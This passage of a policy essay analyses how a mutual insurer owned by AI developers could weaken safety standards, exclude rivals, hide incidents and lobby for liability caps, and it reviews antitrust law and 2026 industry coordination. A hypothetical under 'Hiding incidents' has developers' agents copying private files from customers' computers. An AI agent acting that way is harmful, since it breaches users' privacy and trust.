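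The result depends on how much more often victims win. If their success rate rose only to 15 percent, the mutual would pay $15 million and would gain from the longer tests even under negligence. Courts can also find an industry's usual practice negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though owners did not generally supply them. But it is harder for a judge to decide what tests a careful developer would run on a new kind of AI model than whether a tug should carry a radio, and most of the people qualified to testify have worked for one of the members.

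Even under strict liability, some reasons for weak standards would remain. Victims must still show that the AI system caused the harm. Many American states judge a product's design partly by whether a safer one was practical, so industry practice is still relevant. Members would still reject a precaution that cost them more than it saved the pool. Trout finds that insurance works best as a form of regulation when the law ignores fault, makes a single party exclusively liable, or both.

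Companies have colluded on weak standards without sharing an insurer. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of colluding since the 1950s to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A mutual would give its members a regular place to reach such an agreement, which they could present as a common safety standard.

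### Keeping newcomers out

If the law required developers to carry insurance and only the mutual sold it, the mutual's admission rules would determine who could enter the industry. Suppose it required each new member to deposit $400 million, a fifth of one full claim. That is less than 1 percent of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised by October 2025, but 40 percent of the funds of a start-up with $1 billion. A joint inspection programme that cost every member $10 million a year would also take a larger share of the start-up's money.

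These rules have a legitimate purpose, because when a member cannot pay a call, the others have to pay it. A newcomer without a safety record may also be a greater risk. So an outsider could not easily tell from the rules alone whether the members wanted security or protection from competition.

The mutual might exclude a whole class of competitors by refusing to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. There is a safety argument for this, since a developer cannot recall a downloaded model after discovering a dangerous flaw. But members would also gain commercially. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of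 the safety concerns are sincere, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to protect their lead.

A law can spare small companies by setting a size threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework for federal rules would apply only to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If a compulsory insurance law used the same thresholds, a start-up could begin without insurance. But it would need the mutual's approval just as it became a serious rival, when the members had the most to gain from refusing.

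### Hiding incidents

Liability policies commonly forbid customers from admitting fault or promising payment without the insurer's consent. The insurer usually chooses the lawyers, who can often keep the results of their investigation out of court. The insurer may also settle on condition that the victim stays silent. Any liability insurer can use these methods, but a mutual of AI developers would have an additional reason to do so, because an accident at one member could expose a flaw that all members share.

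Suppose a member discovers that its agents have been copying private files from customers' computers. The mutual privately tells the other four members, who find and fix the same problem. This prevents further harm, so the members could honestly say their confidential system had worked. But the people whose files the agents had already copied would not know they had a claim. A developer outside the mutual would not get the warning and might make the same mistake.

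Some state laws already limit secrecy. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would report major incidents to the US Department of Commerce, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. The draft would also override some state laws on reporting and outside evaluation. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but its effect on secrecy would depend on whether it required as much as the state laws it replaced.

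### Lobbying for limits on liability

A legal cap on damages saves a mutual money without requiring any member to change its behaviour. If the law limited damages to $500 million for an event that did $2 billion of harm, the pool of five under strict liability would pay an average of $50 million a year instead of $200 million. The pool would save $150 million a year, compared with $100 million if all its members delayed releases to test for longer. The public would bear the $1.5 billion of harm above the cap.

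A single developer that pays for a campaign against outside scrutiny shares the benefit with its rivals, so it may prefer to let them pay. A mutual solves this problem because all its members contribute. It would also have the only detailed figures on what AI accidents cost, and could decide which figures to show legislators. Doctors' insurers have campaigned to keep malpractice damages low in much the same way.

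A cap can be defensible if nobody would offer a useful service without it, or if Congress grants it in exchange for guaranteed compensation. But a mutual might ask for the cap and resist the guarantee. Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, has no cap, but it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

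### What American law lets a mutual do

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from federal competition law to the extent that states regulate it. The exemption would help members of a mutual to pool their claims data or write a common policy, but it does not cover everything an insurer does. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the exemption did not apply, partly because the committee's members were practising chiropractors from outside the insurance industry. A committee of AI developers that judged a competitor's next release would be similar, so the exemption might not cover it either.

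The Act also does not protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In the 1970s St. Paul offered doctors in Rhode Island only claims-made policies, and three other insurers allegedly agreed not to sell cover to its customers. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that such an agreement could be a boycott even though it targeted customers rather than competing insurers. In 1993 the Court narrowed its definition of a boycott. Insurers that jointly refuse to sell a policy except on certain terms are not necessarily engaged in a boycott, but they are if they refuse unrelated business to force a customer to accept those terms. A mutual that required secure servers as a condition of cover would probably be safer than one that withdrew all of a member's cover because of a dispute over an uninsured product.

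Developers could conveniently start a mutual under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, which lets businesses with similar liability risks form an insurer that they own, license it in one state, and operate across the country with little regulation by the other states. ALAS, the law firms' mutual, has used this form. Such an insurer can cover members' liability to others but not damage to their own property, and state guarantee funds do not protect its claimants if it fails. The Act forbids it to exclude a business solely to give its members a competitive advantage over that business. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a mutual could nearly always cite another reason, such as finances or safety.

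Ordinary competition law fills some of this gap. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member, but suggested that the answer could differ if the cooperative controlled something competitors needed. Insurance that a developer must have to operate would be a clear example. This gives an excluded developer a good argument, but a lawsuit can take years, and a start-up without permission to operate may not last that long.

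Competitors may also write safety standards together if the standards do not unreasonably restrict competition. In the 1980s steel companies recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against approving plastic tubing for electrical wires, which competed with their steel tubing. The proposal lost by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the companies. But the law generally protects companies that lobby a government directly, even if they do it together and to harm a competitor. A mutual could therefore campaign for a liability cap fairly safely, whatever its motive.

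An agreement to delay products is harder to defend under antitrust law than a common test. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. A mutual could probably require certain tests before cover began, if the tests measured the risk it was insuring. It would face much greater legal risk if its members agreed not to release any models before a set date.

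Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. The Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and it limits damages for ventures that notify the government. The Act would suit a shared testing laboratory better than an agreed release date.

### The dispute over coordination since September 2026

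The leading developers are already arguing about how far they may cooperate on standards and the pace of development, though not on insurance. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing frontier development. In the essay, he asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

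Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, took the same view, according to Business Today. Infocom reports that he said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. It also reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

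Gomez has an obvious commercial interest, as do the companies he criticised. In November, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing an international declaration that includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signing it is consistent with his complaint, which was about who writes the standards.

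The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning shows why this question matters. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency must approve most of its rules. The AI companies, however, plan to launch their body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

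李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives further details from the same report. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The body they are planning would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, and decide which models need evaluation. Its planners do not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, but might add them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry.

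American officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of competition policy at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern. He pointed to a 2014 government statement under which companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement covers warnings about weaknesses much better than release dates, investment plans or the pace of research.

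Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

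Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, and want to represent other paying customers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their products' improvement, and argue that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This closely resembles the engineers' case. But the plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day may not be enough. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

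The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September has the companies meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this could be the most important part of the document if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. Such a waiver would be fragile, because the accord did not change the law, and even formal guidance from the Justice Department would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

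Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. The founders of a mutual could ask for one before adopting its testing and admission rules.

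On 30 November Amodei published a second essay asking Congress to consider compulsory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since the first essay. A legal pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a law are not making an agreement with each other. The pause would not answer Gomez's objection. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large companies could afford its fixed costs while small ones could not.

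### Whether an insurer owned by developers would judge them honestly

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the clearest reason to prefer insurers to auditors. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises proposals in which developers choose and pay a licensed private body to certify their safety. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, was before Congress in 2026. Weil expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier, as banks did when choosing agencies to rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, but doing so would require the expertise it was trying to get from the private sector.

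Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the accident, so it has a reason to judge accurately and to keep checking while the policy runs. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure the insurer could pay. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and he thinks this works because a faulty product would hurt their own customers, but an AI system can harm people who never bought it.

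The argument weakens considerably when the developers own the insurer. The fire insurers who backed the laboratory did not make electrical equipment. In a mutual of five developers, four still lose money if the inspectors are too lenient with the fifth, so some of the incentive Weil describes remains. But those four also compete with the fifth and may want leniency in return when their own releases are inspected. If all five follow the same dangerous practice, every owner of the mutual has a commercial reason to approve it.

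Competition between insurers would not correct this either. Weil expects an insurer that charges too much to lose its customer and one that charges too little to lose money on claims. But a mutual that was the only seller of compulsory cover would have no competitor to lose customers to, and if it charged too little, it could collect the shortfall from the same companies that had wanted the low price.

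Insurers owned by their policyholders have worked well for some property risks. Starting in 1835, mill owners in New England formed fire mutuals that inspected members' factories carefully, because the members' own buildings were at risk. But a liability mutual covers harm to other people, so its members can save money by defeating claims as well as by preventing accidents.

Weil does not expect insurance to deal with the most extreme risks, because a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. A mutual would need these measures at least as much as an insurer with outside owners would.

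### Safeguards against a protective mutual

The table gives a rough judgment of what each safeguard would do and whether members would say less to the mutual as a result.

| Safeguard | Harm it mainly addresses | Likely cost in candour |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | Exclusion of newcomers | Small |
| Reinsurers with their own inspectors | Low standards | Moderate |
| Regulator access to files | Hidden incidents | Large if the regulator can punish what it reads |
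| Public incident reports | Hidden incidents | Small for facts, larger for explanations |
| Open admission | Exclusion of newcomers | Moderate in a small pool |
| Strict liability | Low standards | Probably none, and candour may improve |

Outside directors would help most if they alone voted on admissions and on delays to a member's release, since they would not profit from holding back a competitor. They would have to rely on the mutual's staff to explain the technical evidence, and few qualified people have no ties to the industry. Reported candidates for scientific adviser to the planned standards body include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors normally owe their duty to the company and its owners, so unless the law gave them a duty to the public, an honest outside director might feel obliged to support a cap on damages.

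Reinsurers with their own inspectors would restore part of Weil's argument, because their money comes from outside the industry and they would have no stake in which developer released a model first. But a reinsurer that covered the whole pool would, like the mutual, benefit under negligence law if ordinary practice stayed undemanding. It would also gain from secret settlements and damage caps. If reinsurers covered only a few hundred million dollars, they might not spend much on inspection. Members would probably tell them less than they told the mutual's own staff, for fear of higher prices.

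**Regulator access to files** would make it much harder to hide a pattern of accidents. NRC staff can already read INPO's reports at nuclear plants, and the *Critical Mass* case let the agency withhold the INPO documents it held from the public. To preserve candour, a law could forbid the regulator to punish a company for an honest mistake it reported promptly. Similarly, American pilots report mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection should not cover lies or deliberate violations. Access is also of little use without enough experts to read the files, and some of the standards body's planners think the government's AI testing centre may lack the resources to test increasingly complex frontier models.

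Unlike confidential access, public incident reports would reach victims and developers outside the mutual. Each report could say what the system did, whom it affected, when the company noticed and whether the mutual paid a claim. Engineers' explanations of their mistakes could stay confidential for a time, because people are least willing to write these down for publication. The mutual could make reporting a condition of cover, but the law should require it, because members could vote to relax a condition of their own policy. Public records would also make it harder for the mutual to use selected figures to campaign for a damage cap.

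Open admission means publishing the rules, giving written reasons for a refusal, and letting the applicant appeal to someone outside the industry. The European Commission required something similar when the shipping clubs reinsured independent insurers. A mutual could collect calls in proportion to a member's size instead of demanding a large deposit, or sell a newcomer cover without giving it a vote. The other members would still bear more risk if the newcomer could not pay, so a government that wanted competition might have to guarantee some of the newcomer's calls. Members would probably share less about their accidents as more rivals joined, especially if a rival could copy their methods.

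Strict liability makes records of carelessness less dangerous to keep, because victims no longer need them to win. A member could therefore tell the mutual more about what went wrong, although those records could still support punitive damages. But the mutual would also pay many more claims and gain more from limiting them. With one month of testing, a $500 million cap would save the five-member pool $15 million a year under negligence and $150 million under strict liability. The nuclear industry obtained a cap as part of a legal arrangement that also made it easier for victims to claim, and AI developers would probably ask for a similar exchange.

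None of these safeguards would stop lobbying. A government could make a ban on campaigning a condition of the mutual's licence, if the courts allowed it, but members could still lobby through a trade association. It would be more practical to require the mutual to publish its campaign spending and give legislators its complete claims data, with victims' names removed, so they could calculate how much of the loss a proposed liability cap would leave the public to bear.
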